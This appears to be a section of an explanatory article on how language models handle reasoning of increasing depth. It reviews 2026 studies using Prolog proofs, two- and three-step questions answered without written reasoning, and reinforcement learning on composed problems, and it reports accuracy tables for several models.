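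These plans show that the models can keep track of a changing situation for a long time, but a long plan isn't always a deep composition. If a lift carries a hundred passengers one after another, the same few actions mostly repeat, and most of the trips hardly depend on each other. With blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The published plan lengths also cover only the problems each model solved, so they don't show how fast accuracy falls as plans get longer, and we can't compare that fall with the effect of renaming.

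### Proofs of controlled depth

Logic problems give the experimenter more control over depth. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated problems in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Here is a small problem of the same kind, with depth four:

```
f(X,Y) :- h(X), g(Y,X).
g(X,Y) :- m(Y), k(X).
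m(X)   :- n(X).
n(X)   :- w(X).
h(a).   k(b).   w(a).

?- f(a,b).
```

The first line means that `f` is true of X and Y if `h` is true of X and `g` is true of Y and X, in that order. The fifth line lists facts, and the last is the question of whether `f(a,b)` follows. Proving `f(a,b)` requires `h(a)`, which is a fact, and `g(b,a)`. Proving `g(b,a)` requires `k(b)`, which is also a fact, and `m(a)`. Proving `m(a)` requires `n(a)`, which requires the fact `w(a)`, so the answer is yes. Changing `w(a)` to `w(b)` would make the answer no.

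Half the questions at each depth have the answer yes. Without this balance, a model's accuracy could change with depth just because the mix of answers changes. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) notes that in ProofWriter, an older set of problems with depths up to five, the share of questions with the answer "unknown" falls from 69 per cent at depth zero to 3 per cent at depth five. A model that always answered "unknown" would therefore seem to get much worse with depth.

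Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models released between February and April 2026, all using written reasoning, on problems with depths up to 22. Every model was almost perfect on the shallowest problems, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, deteriorated sharply between 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and still got 67 per cent right at depth 20. Stronger models have come out since, but these results show that models still failed as depth increased, though at greater depths than before.

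A deeper problem in this test is also much longer. The typical problem grows from 133 tokens at depth zero to about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the two factors, the researchers asked four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same programs:

| Depth of question | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Accuracy, same programs at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
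| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

At depth zero, the longer program alone lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. With the program held constant, going from depth zero to depth ten lowered it by about 17 points, so length and depth both matter. The comparison separates depth from the length of the input, but not from the total amount of work, because the proofs branch and a deeper question also requires more facts. In the main test, a Prolog interpreter's trace of a typical successful proof grows from three lines at depth zero to nearly 700 at depth ten.

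### Reasoning or room to write

Some failures on long problems may come from limits on output. Most models in the Prolog study had an output limit of 64,000 tokens, and copying out a depth-22 program once would use nearly all of that. The two Qwen3.5 models ran out of space even at depth 10, where the typical program has only about 2,500 tokens.

The better models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed differently. They wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, so they usually stopped well short of the limit. As the problems got deeper, they increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly said this of 97 out of 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth, but the missing fact appeared in the summary of its reasoning in only 34 cases.

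So the output limit is not the immediate cause of most of these models' errors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues leave open the possibility that a higher limit would help if the models also learned to use it. Either way, the models did not carry out a simple procedure to the end, although an ordinary Prolog interpreter runs the largest programs in about half a second.

Writing out reasoning doesn't always help models generalise. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained models on logical statements with proofs up to a fixed length and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well on broad, shallow problems, but on narrow, deep problems they did worse than models that answered directly.

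### Answering without written reasoning

When a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning, it struggles with questions only a few steps deep. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which takes two steps because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. GPT-4 got 10 per cent of two-step questions and 4 per cent of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 per cent. On four steps, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test relied on a workaround that may have lowered its scores. There is also a small chance that its scores are much too high because it sometimes reasoned without the test detecting it.

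The same study also tested the effect of adding a single step. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, 86 per cent of the time. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it was right only 7 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 per cent.

A shortage of layers cannot explain all the errors. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 60 and 34 per cent came from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, and without this meaningless filler they were 46 and 18 per cent. Filler gives the model more positions to compute with but no more layers. Recalling the facts is also part of the difficulty. When the prompt repeated the question along with tables of all the facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-step and three-step question right, and over 75 per cent of those with four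 steps.

Well-known facts may already appear together in the training text, so *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented ones. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, although they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This is a failure of substitution at a depth of only two, and it resembles the result of Kohli and colleagues, in whose experiments ordinary transformers could not chain facts they had learned only separately.

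Ordinary training seems to produce the ability to answer two-step questions, but slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model correctly answered one-step questions about birth years at least 99 per cent of the time. On two-step versions, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, and most other models performed close to chance. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

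### Reinforcement learning on shallow problems

Most models that reason at length learned to do so partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to imitate worked solutions. If reinforcement learning on shallow compositions also improves performance on deeper ones, developers do not need examples of every depth.

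Supervised training has had little success in getting models to generalise to longer problems. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, it got slightly better at those problems but worse at problems with two added clauses. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on compositions of three functions and tested them on new compositions of two to eight. After supervised training alone, accuracy dropped quickly as the number of functions increased. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average.

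*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these pairs also improved results on chains of three problems, compared with reinforcement learning on single problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
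| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These gains go only one link beyond the training chains. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning helped most on tests of productivity, but mainly at lengths close to those in training. All these models were pre-trained, so "deeper than in training" means only deeper than in the final training stage.

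Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models needed training on combined tasks to learn how the skills interact. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model often scored above 69 per cent on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two of them.

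*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with new combinations of features, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code fairly directly, while combining two mathematical skills may require a new strategy. If so, success depends on how the parts fit together as well as on the training method.

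The shape of a composition matters too, as Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The numbers 8, 4, 3 and 2 can make 24 in at least two ways:

```
(8 − 4) × (3 × 2)      three operations, depth two
8 × (4 − (3 − 2))      three operations, depth three
```

After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones. Even among expressions of the same depth, they had lasting trouble with those that nest to the right. This may be because a model writing such an expression from left to right has to choose the outermost operation before it reaches the innermost one.
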